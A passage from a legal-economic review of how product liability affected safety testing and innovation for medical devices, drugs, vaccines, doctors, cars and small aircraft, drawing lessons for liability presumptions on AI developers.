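Medical implants offer a well-documented parallel to the negative effect that Viscusi and Moore found at very high liability costs. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, filed for bankruptcy after many of its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. DuPont and other large suppliers had warned device makers that suppliers were not responsible for testing the finished implants. After the lawsuits, many of these suppliers stopped selling materials for implants, which made up only a small part of their business.

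*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that lawsuits over jaw and breast implants led to much less innovation in implants. An earlier version (Galasso and Luo, 2019) estimated that implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices, even excluding jaw and breast implants. Implant patents by American companies also fell relative to those by foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This makes it less likely that the decline happened because patients lost interest in implants. The companies that supplied polymers for implants did not patent fewer polymers.

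In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit from fewer failed implants.

A frontier developer that sells model access to thousands of businesses is in a similar position to DuPont. Galasso and Luo warn that suppliers of general-purpose inputs may abandon the riskiest uses when harm is hard to predict and the customers are small companies that would go bankrupt if sued. They name AI and robotics as likely examples. A developer facing a presumption of liability for medical harm might bar medical start-ups from using its model, and would then have less reason to test the model's medical advice. The comparison is imperfect because DuPont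 could not easily test or redesign other companies' implants, while a developer can test and retrain its own model.

### What device makers did during lawsuits

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines what companies do when patients sue them, whereas the studies above concern the threat of lawsuits or lawsuits against others. It follows 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020 and counts new products using applications to the FDA. It identifies major lawsuits using multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of similar cases from around the country. Sixteen of the companies faced 37 of these proceedings, which contained 215,483 individual cases. This is a working paper, and its estimates may differ from those in the version in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* (Galasso and Luo, 2026).

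The working paper compares each company's record in a narrow product category, such as pulmonary valves, in years with and without an active lawsuit. In categories that attracted lawsuits, a company's chance of applying to sell at least one new device fell from 37% in a year without litigation to about 22% in a year with it, a drop of roughly 40%. The lawsuits typically lasted about seven years, and applications returned to their earlier level around the second year after the litigation ended. For other companies selling the same kind of device, the chance fell by about 6 percentage points.

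If lawsuits caused the drop in applications by using up money and managers' time, the company's other products should have suffered too. Instead, applications held steady in closely related categories and rose by about 5 percentage points in more distant categories within the same medical specialty. Applications for the type of device involved in the lawsuit stayed low until the end of long and short lawsuits alike. They should have recovered during the longer ones if the drop only reflected the years it takes to develop a safer device.

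Galasso and Luo suspect that companies were waiting for the lawsuits to finish, and people in the industry told them the same. If a company redesigns a device, the plaintiffs' lawyers may argue that the redesign proves the original was defective. States differ on whether a jury may hear this argument, but lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit. As with strategic ignorance, companies fear creating evidence, but here the fear delays a safer product instead of a test. An AI developer could face the same choice about adding a safeguard after an injury, although every week of delay would risk more injuries and claims.

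The decline was not significantly different for companies that won, but this comparison is weak because very few companies clearly lost. If the lawsuit itself causes most of the decline, a presumption may influence developers mainly by making people more willing to sue, and less by changing who wins at trial.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. When Galasso and Luo compared only devices with very similar technology, the estimate shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 10, and the statistical support was weaker.

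### Whether the new devices were safer

Fewer applications do not necessarily mean less testing. A company might have tested each device for longer before applying, or abandoned devices that did badly. Patenting did not fall during the lawsuits and may have risen, which suggests that research continued.

Some of that research moved towards safety. During a lawsuit, a company's chance of filing at least one safety-related patent in the relevant field rose by about 3 percentage points, then returned to normal. Galasso and Luo used a rough method to identify these patents, searching titles and abstracts for words such as "reliable" and "failure".

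The devices also seem to have improved. The share of reported problems that involved injury or death was 21 percentage points lower for devices that companies introduced during a lawsuit, and 47 points lower for those introduced after it. Injuries per patient would be the ideal measure, but nobody had complete figures on how many patients used each device. The share could have fallen because people reported more minor faults. The total number of reports also fell, which counts against that explanation, but the total could have fallen because fewer doctors used the devices. The share could also have fallen because doctors stopped using the devices on their sickest patients.

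Even if the devices were safer, companies may have chosen less ambitious designs instead of testing more.

### Public and hidden injury reports

American device makers must report certain injuries, deaths and malfunctions involving their products to the FDA. The agency normally puts these reports in a public database, but from 1999 to 2019 it let makers of some devices submit summaries to a second, unpublished database. This database eventually covered about 100 product categories and 5.8 million reports. Kaiser Health News revealed it in March 2019, and the programme ended that June. The FDA said the summaries were in a format the public database could not handle.

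Galasso and Luo used the two databases to compare reports that lawyers could see with similar reports that they could not. An extra 1,000 public reports in a year about a company's devices in one category was associated with a rise of about 0.4 percentage points in the chance of major litigation. That is a large increase relative to the average chance across all companies and categories, which was also about 0.4%. Extra hidden reports made no difference to the chance of litigation.

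Plaintiffs' lawyers search the public database for patterns and use what they find to recruit clients. Federal law generally keeps a manufacturer's mandatory reports out of evidence, so the reports probably help lawyers mainly by showing them where to look. Barring juries from seeing an AI developer's published test results might therefore do little to reduce the number of lawsuits those results prompt.

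Hidden reports may have led to fewer lawsuits partly because they were less serious. The FDA told companies not to use the programme for deaths or some serious injuries, although 39% of the hidden reports involved patients who were injured or died. The FDA also began the programme with 12 device categories whose problems it considered well known, but the result was much the same when Galasso and Luo left those categories out.

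The finding gives an AI developer more reason to avoid publishing test results than to avoid testing. A developer that tests privately can fix what it finds without drawing lawyers' attention, until somebody sues and obtains the results through discovery. In the worked example, where victims have a 70% chance of winning, testing costs the developer $6.1 million and not testing costs $7 million. Suppose that publishing the results raised the victims' chance to 90% for the harm that remained after the repair. Testing would then cost $6.7 million, so a developer that had to publish would still test. If publishing were optional, the developer would keep the results private unless publishing them brought in $600,000 worth of customers or goodwill.

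An injury report concerns a patient who may already have a legal claim, whereas a pre-release test shows what could happen to somebody later. Publishing test results should therefore attract fewer lawsuits than publishing a list of users' injuries.

### Immunity for devices that passed a full review

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law preempts most state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Manufacturers do not get this protection for devices that reach the market through the quicker 510(k) process. In *Medical Device Dangers*, Horvath, a law professor and former doctor, examines how the two systems affect companies' incentives to study their products' risks.

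| Type of device | Are clinical trials needed? | Can injured patients sue under state law? |
|---|---|---|
| New high-risk device (premarket approval) | Generally yes | Mostly no |
| Device similar to one already on sale (510(k)) | Usually not | Yes |
| Modified version of an approved high-risk device | Rarely | Mostly no |

For the first two types, either the regulator or the courts give the company a strong reason to investigate. For the third, neither does, even though some companies have modified a device dozens or hundreds of times. A safe harbour for AI could create the same problem if a developer kept its protection while repeatedly updating a model that had once passed its tests. Lawmakers could prevent this by ending the protection after a significant change unless the developer tested the model again.

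Galasso and Luo found that *Riegel* reduced the chance of major litigation over fully reviewed devices by about 3 percentage points relative to high-risk 510(k) devices. The remaining lawsuits no longer coincided with fewer new products, perhaps because they concerned manufacturing errors rather than design. In *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020), Gentry and McMichael found that approvals rose after the ruling in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones.

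Companies therefore seem to value immunity and to adjust their products to benefit from it. This supports the idea that a reliable safe harbour could persuade an AI developer to run the tests that qualify for it. But device makers already had to run trials to sell these products, so *Riegel* gave them immunity for tests they would have run anyway. The main study cost an average of $31 million and took nearly five years, according to an estimate Horvath cites. The rise in approvals also suggests that AI developers might pass the required tests and then use their immunity to release riskier models.

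Galasso and Luo used *Riegel* and the hidden database to check whether lawsuits caused the decline in new devices, because each changed the number of lawsuits for reasons that had little to do with a company's research plans. The results again pointed to a decline, but the estimated drop in probability was more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The results therefore support the direction of the main finding but are no use for estimating its size.

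### Replacing regulation with liability

The FDA has also moved in the opposite direction, ending its review of some devices and exposing their makers to more lawsuits. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied low-risk products such as ventilator tubing after the agency moved them from moderate to minimal regulation. Their makers no longer needed clearance, but they could no longer defend themselves in court by arguing that they had complied with the FDA's requirements.

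After the FDA deregulated one group of medical devices and their makers lost the compliance defence, severe injuries and deaths fell compared with those from similar devices whose regulation had not changed. Companies also filed more safety-related patents. Larger companies accounted for most of the improvement, which Rogers attributes to the judgment-proof problem being worse for small companies. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost the compliance defence, safety did not detectably change. This is good evidence that the extra liability, and not deregulation alone, made the first group safer.

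This result is probably the most encouraging for supporters of liability, but it comes from simple products that companies already understood well. Rogers argues that premarket testing is more valuable early in a technology's life, when companies are still discovering how it can fail, and that removing review too soon can increase the danger. Frontier models are closer to that early stage than ventilator tubing is.

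### Differences between devices and AI models

No study of devices or manufacturing isolates a change in the burden of proof. The state caps changed how much victims could win, the implant lawsuits changed whom they sued, and *Riegel* changed whether they could sue. A company that cares only about its expected damages should respond the same way to a presumption that changes those damages by the same amount. But a presumption that a developer can rebut with test records also changes how valuable those records are to the developer, and none of these studies can show how companies respond to that.

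The FDA also regulated device makers throughout. It required a minimum amount of testing for the riskiest devices, so liability could only add to that amount. AI developers in the United States face much weaker requirements, so liability could change their behavior more. But American lawyers have no database of AI injuries comparable to the FDA's database for devices, so AI developers may be less likely to be sued.

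The pause in new devices would probably look different for AI. A device maker can keep selling an old hip implant for seven years while a lawsuit continues, but a developer that stopped releasing models for that long would lose most of its customers. Device makers also confined the damage to one product category. A general-purpose model gives medical advice, writes software and talks to lonely teenagers, so a lawsuit about one use could delay a release for every use, and could also lead the developer to test the whole model more.

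For AI systems that are themselves medical devices, even the protection in *Riegel* is uncertain. Some reach the market through the "de novo" process, for devices with no equivalent already on sale. Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024), in *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, point out that the Supreme Court has never decided how preemption applies to these devices. Their developers cannot be sure that passing the FDA's review will protect them from lawsuits.

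AI developers also have more control over the evidence. A surgeon who sees an implant fail can report it whether or not the manufacturer wants to know. Much of the evidence about an AI system consists of records that the developer designed. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) calls one result "algorithmic defensive design", in which developers shape both a system's medical recommendations and the record on which their later liability depends. For example, a developer could build a medical chatbot that adds a warning to every answer and logs the warnings, without testing whether patients who read them go to hospital in time.

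## Evidence from medicines, vaccines and medical practice

The FDA requires a company to run clinical trials before it can sell a new drug in the United States, so much of the testing would happen even if nobody could sue. The company typically gives the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers, then to 100 or so patients and finally to more than 1,000, according to *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, by Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010). Trials of this size still miss rare dangers. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including anyone who suffers it. Liability therefore mainly affects whether the company keeps studying the drug after approval, what warnings it gives, and when it withdraws the drug.

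Philipson and colleagues model a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety. If lawsuits alone would have produced less safety than that, raising liability makes the drug more expensive but no safer. If they would have produced more, liability still improves safety. Similarly, if a regulator required the $2 million test in the worked example, the developer would run it whatever its chance of losing in court. A presumption that raised that chance from 30% to 70% would then change nothing, because the developer repairs a known flaw even at 30%.

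Philipson and colleagues think that the FDA usually requires more testing than lawsuits would produce. They cite a 1993 RAND report, which found that drug companies seldom run more trials than the agency demands. This finding is evidence against the idea that lawsuits lead to extra testing before launch, though less so for AI, where American requirements are weaker.

### When required testing was weak

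The FDA approved DES for use in pregnancy in 1947, when drug makers had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. A controlled trial in 1953 found that DES did not prevent miscarriages. Doctors kept prescribing it until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the patients' daughters. The makers had never tested DES on pregnant mice, which the New York jury in *Bichler* later found they should have done.

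The threat of lawsuits did not fill the gap that the regulator had left, but that threat was weak. A company in 1947 had little reason to expect a claim from a patient's unborn daughter, who would usually be unable to find out which company had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let such daughters sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company had to pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. The ruling came more than thirty years too late to influence the testing of DES. A similar rule might help the victims of a hacker who used an unidentified downloaded model.

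A polio vaccine disaster is a better test of strict liability. In April 1955 the US government licensed the vaccine within hours of hearing that a large trial had succeeded. Cutter Laboratories then sold batches that still contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. The vaccine scientist Paul Offit recounts in the New York Academy of Sciences' *Are Lawyers the Problem with Flu Vaccines* that a jury found Cutter not negligent, because of the rush and the lack of clear standards, but still held the company liable and awarded $150,000.

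Plaintiffs who sue AI developers for negligence could face the same difficulty, since a jury may hesitate to call a company careless when there is no accepted testing standard. Strict liability avoids this difficulty. But regulators tightened the vaccine's safety tests within months of the disaster, long before the verdict, so the lawsuit does not explain the improvement.

### Drug makers after approval

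Drug makers have a continuing duty to keep up with research and reports of adverse reactions, as the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) explains. They can still be tempted not to follow up a warning sign. In 2000 a trial by Merck found about four times as many heart attacks among patients who took its painkiller Vioxx as among those who took an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and did not complete a trial designed to settle the question. In 2004 a trial of whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps revealed the danger, and Merck withdrew the drug. Three years later it agreed to a $4.85 billion settlement fund.

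Merck behaved much as the theory of strategic ignorance predicts, but fear of losing a best-selling drug could explain its behaviour just as well. The size of the settlement also shows that ignorance of a danger is a poor defence once the company or someone else discovers it.

Liability can also drive safe drugs from the market. Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, drew partly on interviews at three large drug companies. He found that liability encouraged safer designs for medical devices but also led companies to withdraw products that doctors generally considered beneficial. Good test results did not protect the maker of the morning-sickness drug Bendectin from the cost of proving its case repeatedly. The company won about two-thirds of the trials, and later studies found no measurable risk to the baby, but it stopped selling the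 drug because of the cost of the lawsuits. Hospital admissions for morning sickness then doubled.

Twenty years later, Garber reviewed the evidence again in *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* (2013) and concluded that nobody could determine whether the benefits of drug liability exceeded its costs. Almost all the plausible examples of withdrawn products and higher prices dated from before 1990. He was more confident that companies are less likely to withhold safety information from the FDA or doctors when they can be held liable for doing so. Other features of the liability system work badly, including the incentive to add warnings that don't help anyone and the vague standards for punitive damages.

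For AI, this suggests that liability might do more to enforce a duty to report test results than to make developers invent new tests, but only if such a duty already exists.

Generic drugs are a case in which the company that makes most of the sales has little reason to investigate. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal law preempts state claims that a generic drug carried inadequate warnings. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Innovator Liability Still Not Viable After Pliva v. Mensing* (2012) explains that the generic maker could not have changed the drug's safety information because federal law requires it to match the brand-name version. Citeline's *Post-Mensing Blues* reports that some courts still let other kinds of claim proceed.

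About seven in ten drugs sold at the time were generics. The brand-name company remained liable for its own warnings but often made only a small share of the sales. In 2017, California's highest court held that even people injured by a generic can sue the brand-name company over the warnings it wrote.

The ruling in *PLIVA* is weak evidence about pre-launch testing, because generic makers mostly show that their version works like the original instead of repeating the full trials. The closest parallel in AI is a company that sells a lightly modified copy of another developer's model. If that company were immune from liability and the original developer earned nothing from the copy, neither would have much reason to study how people were using the copy.

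### The vaccine scheme of 1986

Lawsuits over childhood vaccines rose sharply in the early 1980s, many of them alleging that the whooping-cough vaccine had caused brain damage. Philipson and colleagues measure the cost of this litigation by extending a method the economist Richard Manning used in 1994. They compare DTP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, with DT, which leaves out the whooping-cough component. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents. At the peak in 1986, liability accounted for nearly 96% of the price of DTP.

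Two of the three American companies that made DTP left the market, and shortages followed in 1984. Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985 about 1 million fewer children were properly immunised against polio and the diseases DTP prevents because of the change in liability. The companies had no safer version ready to sell, so higher liability mainly affected prices and supply.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Since October 1988, injured people have had to claim first from a public fund financed by a tax on vaccines. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the time within which they must appear. If a person's injury matches the table, a presumption of causation applies, and they do not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. By 2009 the fund had compensated 2,355 people, with an average award of about $1 million.

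This presumption helps victims but gives manufacturers little reason to test, because the fund pays the award. The original tax was at least higher for more dangerous types of vaccine, at $4.56 for DTP and 6 cents for DT. In 1998 Congress replaced it with a flat 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. A public fund for AI injuries would have the same weakness if every developer paid the same rate, however well it tested its models.

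By 1995 the price of DTP, excluding the tax, had fallen by 34% in real terms, while the price of DT had risen slightly. Philipson and colleagues find no sign that vaccines became more dangerous. Vaccines introduced before the scheme averaged 15.4 adverse event reports per 100,000 doses and those introduced afterwards averaged 9.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

The safety comparison is much weaker than the price comparison. Anyone can file a report, nobody checks whether the vaccine caused the problem, and the figures use the number of children of the recommended age instead of the number of doses they received. By this measure, DTaP, which replaced DTP because it was safer, looks almost twice as dangerous, with 8.4 reports compared with 4.4 for DTP.

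DTaP shows that manufacturers kept improving vaccines after the scheme began, although Japan had been using vaccines of this kind since 1981. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that this left nobody to make sure companies kept their designs up to date, since the FDA does not require them to develop a safer vaccine. A safe harbour for AI could likewise leave nobody to make sure developers keep their designs up to date.

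Protection from lawsuits might even increase the total amount of testing by making new products more profitable. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, found that policies to increase vaccine use were associated with a 2.5-fold rise in clinical trials of new vaccines. She studied the 1986 Act alongside recommendations and insurance coverage that increased demand, so the rise does not measure the effect of immunity alone. In an earlier version, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, she detected no increase in preclinical work or patents. Companies seem to have taken more existing ideas through trials, but they did not necessarily test each vaccine more thoroughly.

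### Reversed burdens of proof in Germany

Germany and China have both changed the burden of proof. Since August 2002, Germany's Medicines Act has presumed that a drug caused a patient's injury if it was capable of doing so in the circumstances of the case. A court considers the drug's composition and dose, how long the patient took it, when the injury appeared and the patient's health. The presumption does not apply if something other than a drug could also have caused the injury. A patient who had a heart attack after taking a painkiller could therefore lose the presumption because they had smoked for thirty years.

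The same reform gave patients the right to ask a drug company what it knows about side effects, interactions and suspected cases if the facts suggest that its drug caused their injury. Patients can also ask the drug regulators, which makes it harder for a company to withhold bad results. Like the EU's disclosure orders, both rights cover only existing information, so patients can't learn what a study would have found if nobody ran it.

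The reform is weak evidence of how a presumption affects testing before launch, because drug makers already had to run trials to satisfy European regulators. One country's rules also give a company little reason to test more if it sells the same product elsewhere. The same problem applies to Finland and Luxembourg, which removed the state-of-the-art defence.

German medical malpractice law has a presumption that depends more directly on testing. If a doctor does not do a medically necessary test that would probably have shown something serious, and ignoring that result would have been a gross error, the court presumes that the missing test caused the patient's injury. Courts developed this rule, and lawmakers wrote it into the Civil Code in 2013. Another provision presumes that a doctor did not take an important step if the patient's records do not mention it.

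These rules resemble Klass's proposal for pesticides and would help with the Florida pastor's causation problem. The patient still has to show what the test would probably have found. That is easier in medicine than in AI, because the illness has usually developed by the time of the trial, and an expert can infer from it what the scan the doctor should have ordered would have shown.

### China's experiment, 2002–2010

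China went further in April 2002, when it began requiring hospitals sued for malpractice to prove both that they were not at fault and that their treatment had not caused the injury. The Tort Liability Law, which took effect in July 2010, largely returned the burden to patients, but kept a presumption of fault against hospitals that broke medical regulations or hid, forged or destroyed records. Wang and Oliphant (2012), in *Yangge Dance*, compare China's malpractice reforms to a folk dance with three steps forward and two back. Xi and Yang (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of the Reversal of the Burden of Proof*, attribute the decision to drop the full reversal to lobbying by the medical profession.

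The period should offer some of the best evidence on what a reversal does. Hu (2026) writes in *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* that the 2002 rule led some hospitals to overtreat patients or wrongly turn them away, but gives no measurements. Comparing the number of tests before and after 2002 would not isolate the rule's effect, because much else was changing. Chinese hospitals charged for their services and had reason to behave like businesses, and the government began major health reforms after the SARS epidemic of 2003.

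Courts also played a smaller part than the formal rules suggest. About 80% of medical disputes ended outside the legal system, according to *Doctors in Chinese public hospitals*. Liebman (2016) found in *Malpractice Mobs* that the threat of violence led hospitals to settle for more than a court would have awarded. A hospital that fears violence may order extra tests whoever has the burden of proof.

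The evidence is better on how Chinese hospitals react to being sued. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023) found that one more malpractice suit raised a hospital's spending per patient visit by 2.8% in the same year and by as much as 8.8% in the long run. Most of the increase went on drugs and diagnostic tests, and patients' health changed little.

*Thought Leadership Brief #90*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's IEMS, compares hospitals that lost lawsuits with hospitals that won. After losing, hospitals had 80.9% more MRI scans that found nothing wrong, while the winners showed no significant change. This differs from the American device makers, whose new products declined about as much whether they won or lost. The hospital result gives some indirect support to the idea that a presumption would increase testing, because a presumption makes defendants lose more often. But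 much of the extra testing seems to have been of little use, and the hospitals could charge for it.

### Doctors who can and cannot be sued

The strongest evidence that liability changes testing comes from American military hospitals. Active-duty service members cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but their families can, and so can anyone the military sends to a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these differences to compare similar patients with and without the right to sue. It also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many service members to civilian hospitals where they could sue.

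*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of a study of military health care, reports that spending on hospital care was about 5% lower for patients who could not sue, and diagnostic testing was 22% lower. The tests were common ones, mostly imaging and endoscopy. The health of patients who could not sue did not measurably suffer, which suggests that many of the extra tests given to other patients had little medical value. The results may not apply everywhere, since many military doctors earn a salary and service members are healthier than most patients.

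When a family member sues over care on a military base, the federal government, not the doctor, pays any damages. Doctors there may therefore be trying to avoid the lawsuit itself and the harm to their careers. If AI developers' staff have the same concerns, a liability presumption could influence them even at a company that can easily afford the damages.

Liability may sometimes lead doctors to do less. Frakes and Gruber (2020) found in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* that immunity from liability was associated with more caesarean sections and more intensive treatment in childbirth. Doctors who could be sued seem to have avoided some risky procedures. Similarly, a developer facing liability might stop its chatbot from answering medical questions.

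Smaller changes in the law have had mixed effects. Kessler and McClellan found in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) that spending on elderly patients with serious heart disease was 5% to 9% lower in states that directly limited malpractice damages, and outcomes were no worse. But Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made it much harder to win a case over emergency care, and a researcher who studied the changes reported in ACEP Now (2015) that doctors there ordered about as many scans as before.

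Doctors' fear of lawsuits may affect testing more than the legal rules do. Another study, described in I.M. Matters' *Fear of malpractice suits prompts more tests, emergency department referrals* (2013), covered elderly patients with new chest pain, headaches or back pain. Patients whose doctors worried more about lawsuits received more tests, whether or not their state had adopted common limits on malpractice claims. The emergency-care result is probably more relevant to presumptions, because those states changed what patients had to prove without abolishing their right to sue. A change in the burden of proof may do little if the people who decide on testing don't notice it, although a large AI developer has lawyers to tell them.

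### Why a developer's tests differ from a doctor's

Suppose a patient has a one in 5,000 chance of a hidden blood clot that would cause $1 million of harm, and a $500 scan would find it in time to prevent it. The scan prevents an average of $200 of harm, so it isn't worth its cost. But if an insurer pays, the scan costs the doctor nothing, and even a small chance of being sued is a reason to order it. A doctor who had to pay the $500 would not order the scan even if injured patients were certain to win their lawsuits. Much of the response that Frakes and Gruber measured may depend on someone else paying, whereas an AI developer pays for its own tests and for any delay they cause.

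The results also have different legal consequences:

| | Doctor who orders a scan | Developer that evaluates its model |
|---|---|---|
| A bad result is evidence that | The patient is ill | The product is flawed |
| After a bad result | The doctor treats the patient | The developer repairs the model, delays it or accepts a known risk |
| A good result is evidence that | The doctor checked this patient | The model passed this test, though it may fail in other ways |
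| If nobody ran the test | The patient's illness often shows what it would have found | An expert may need a saved copy of the model to find out |

A scan therefore rarely creates evidence against the doctor who orders it, unless the doctor ignores the result, whereas an AI evaluation can create evidence that everyone the model later injures can use against the developer. The military study is good evidence that professionals run more tests when testing protects them, but it can't show what a company does when a test might produce evidence against its own product.

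Hospitals investigating their own mistakes are in a position more like an AI developer's. American states generally protect doctors' reviews of each other's work from disclosure in malpractice suits, and in 2005 Congress added federal protection for safety information that hospitals send to approved outside organisations. Lawmakers evidently feared that hospitals would otherwise avoid investigating their mistakes. The federal law does not cover the patient's own medical record, so patients keep access to the most direct evidence of their treatment. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's voluntary safety research while leaving victims access to their conversations with the AI and the results of required tests.

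AI developers, like doctors, could still pass the cost of their caution on to others, through the defensive design Chan describes. For example, a chatbot that sent everyone with chest pain to an emergency department would cost its developer almost nothing, while patients, insurers and hospitals would pay for the unnecessary visits.

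## Evidence from cars, aircraft and automated vehicles

Carmakers resemble AI developers more than drug companies or doctors do. They run their own crash tests, and a bad result counts against every car of that model. American carmakers also certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and they don't need a regulator's approval before selling it. The threat of lawsuits can therefore have more influence on how much they test.

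### Regulation, reputation and lawsuits

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that lawsuits probably add little to the safety of widely sold products, because customers and regulators already punish companies for dangerous ones. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports in the mid-1980s that its cars accelerated on their own, although government researchers later blamed the drivers.

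The studies reviewed here found no clear drop in accidents when liability rose. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than it had before. John Graham detected no effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five vehicle safety problems and concluded that lawsuits had not been necessary for any of the improvements, although they may have hastened some. Viscusi notes that road deaths fell from 21.65 per 100 million miles in 1923 to 1.33 in 2008, and that accident trends appear unrelated to surges in liability costs.

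These measures are imprecise because road deaths also depend on drink-driving, seat belts and the roads. A carmaker could test much more thoroughly without any visible change in the national figures.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, object that Polinsky and Shavell demand much stronger evidence for lawsuits than for markets and regulators. Customers often learn of a danger too late. For example, defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths before the recall. Goldberg and Zipursky also cite a 1983 study in which executives of large companies told interviewers that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though liability often gave them no clear direction.

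An important objection to the accident studies is that they measure the effect of moving from negligence to strict liability, not what would happen if nobody could sue. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to abolish product liability, but it doesn't help supporters of presumptions much. Like strict liability, a presumption would add to existing liability, so the studies are a reasonable guide to its effects, and they found no measurable improvement in safety.

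Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for AI than for cars, because AI developers in the United States face much less safety regulation than carmakers do. They also accept that liability is more useful when a product injures strangers, who can't punish the company by buying from a competitor.

### Defects that lawyers uncovered

Lawsuits can also improve safety by revealing what a company knows. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) compared recalls that followed lawsuits with other recalls. Those that followed lawsuits were four times larger on average and mostly involved more dangerous defects, according to *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a summary by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for the right to sue. This does not show that the lawsuits caused the recalls, since lawyers have good reason to choose large and dangerous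 defects.

Individual cases are more persuasive. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after the ignition switch in her Chevrolet slipped out of position and cut the engine. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer compared switches from different years and found that General Motors had strengthened the switch without changing its part number. The company recalled 2.6 million cars over the switch in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

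Lawyers who find signs of a defect do not always tell regulators. In 2001 The New York Times reported that some plaintiffs' lawyers and their consultants had noticed the pattern of Firestone tire failures in 1996 but had not told the federal regulator, fearing that an inconclusive investigation would hurt their cases.

Both discoveries came years after the cars went on sale. They could influence testing before release only by convincing other companies that hidden problems tend to come out.

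### The Ford Pinto

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, another car hit it from behind, and it caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. The jury heard that prototypes had leaked fuel in Ford's crash tests after rear impacts at about 20 miles an hour, and that possible fixes would have cost about $2 to $15 a car. In 1978 it awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld that amount in 1981.

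Popular accounts focus on a different document, a Ford memo that valued a human life at $200,000. It compared the $137 million cost of safety improvements with the $49.5 million cost of the deaths, injuries and burned vehicles they would prevent. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected these accounts in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had written the memo for the federal regulator and took the value of a life from the regulator's own estimates. The memo covered fires after rollovers in all American cars and light trucks, not rear-end crashes in Pintos, and the jury never saw it.

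With this correction, the case is better evidence that juries punish companies for ignoring test results than that they punish companies for testing. Ford found the weakness before launch and sold the car without the cheap fixes. If it had never run the tests, the lawyers would have lost some of their best evidence, but they could have run their own crash tests on a Pinto.

The memo's reputation still gives companies a reason not to write down this kind of calculation, even though a developer has to make one to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. In an experiment Viscusi published in 2000, almost 500 mock jurors did not set lower punitive awards against companies that had weighed the cost of a fix against the lives it would save. They tended to set larger awards when the company had placed a higher value on each life, so a company could pay more for taking safety more seriously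 in its analysis.

Ford recalled the Pinto in June 1978, four months after the verdict and during a federal investigation. Polinsky and Shavell, drawing on Graham's research, mainly credit bad publicity and the regulator for Ford's safety improvements. They point out that Ford modified older Pintos even though this could have looked like an admission of guilt. Fear of appearing to admit guilt seems to have delayed redesigns by medical device makers. The lawsuits were part of the bad publicity, so their effect is hard to separate from that of Ford's reputation.

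### Immunity for older aircraft

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 provides a cleaner test. It ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that were more than 18 years old. The exemption applied immediately to about 65% of small American aircraft. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) cites a government estimate that lawsuits against typical manufacturers fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

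The published version, Helland and Tabarrok (2012), uses the 18-year cut-off to estimate how liability affects accidents. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok reports that the end of liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. In the earlier version, owners flew aircraft past the cut-off less often, and less often at night. They and their pilots were also more likely to file flight plans and wear seat belts.

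The manufacturer had designed and built each aircraft 18 years before its liability ended, so by then it could do little to change its own investment in safety. The fall in accidents therefore shows how owners and pilots responded when they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay. It is not evidence that liability fails to make manufacturers more careful. Part of the fall also came from less flying rather than safer flying.

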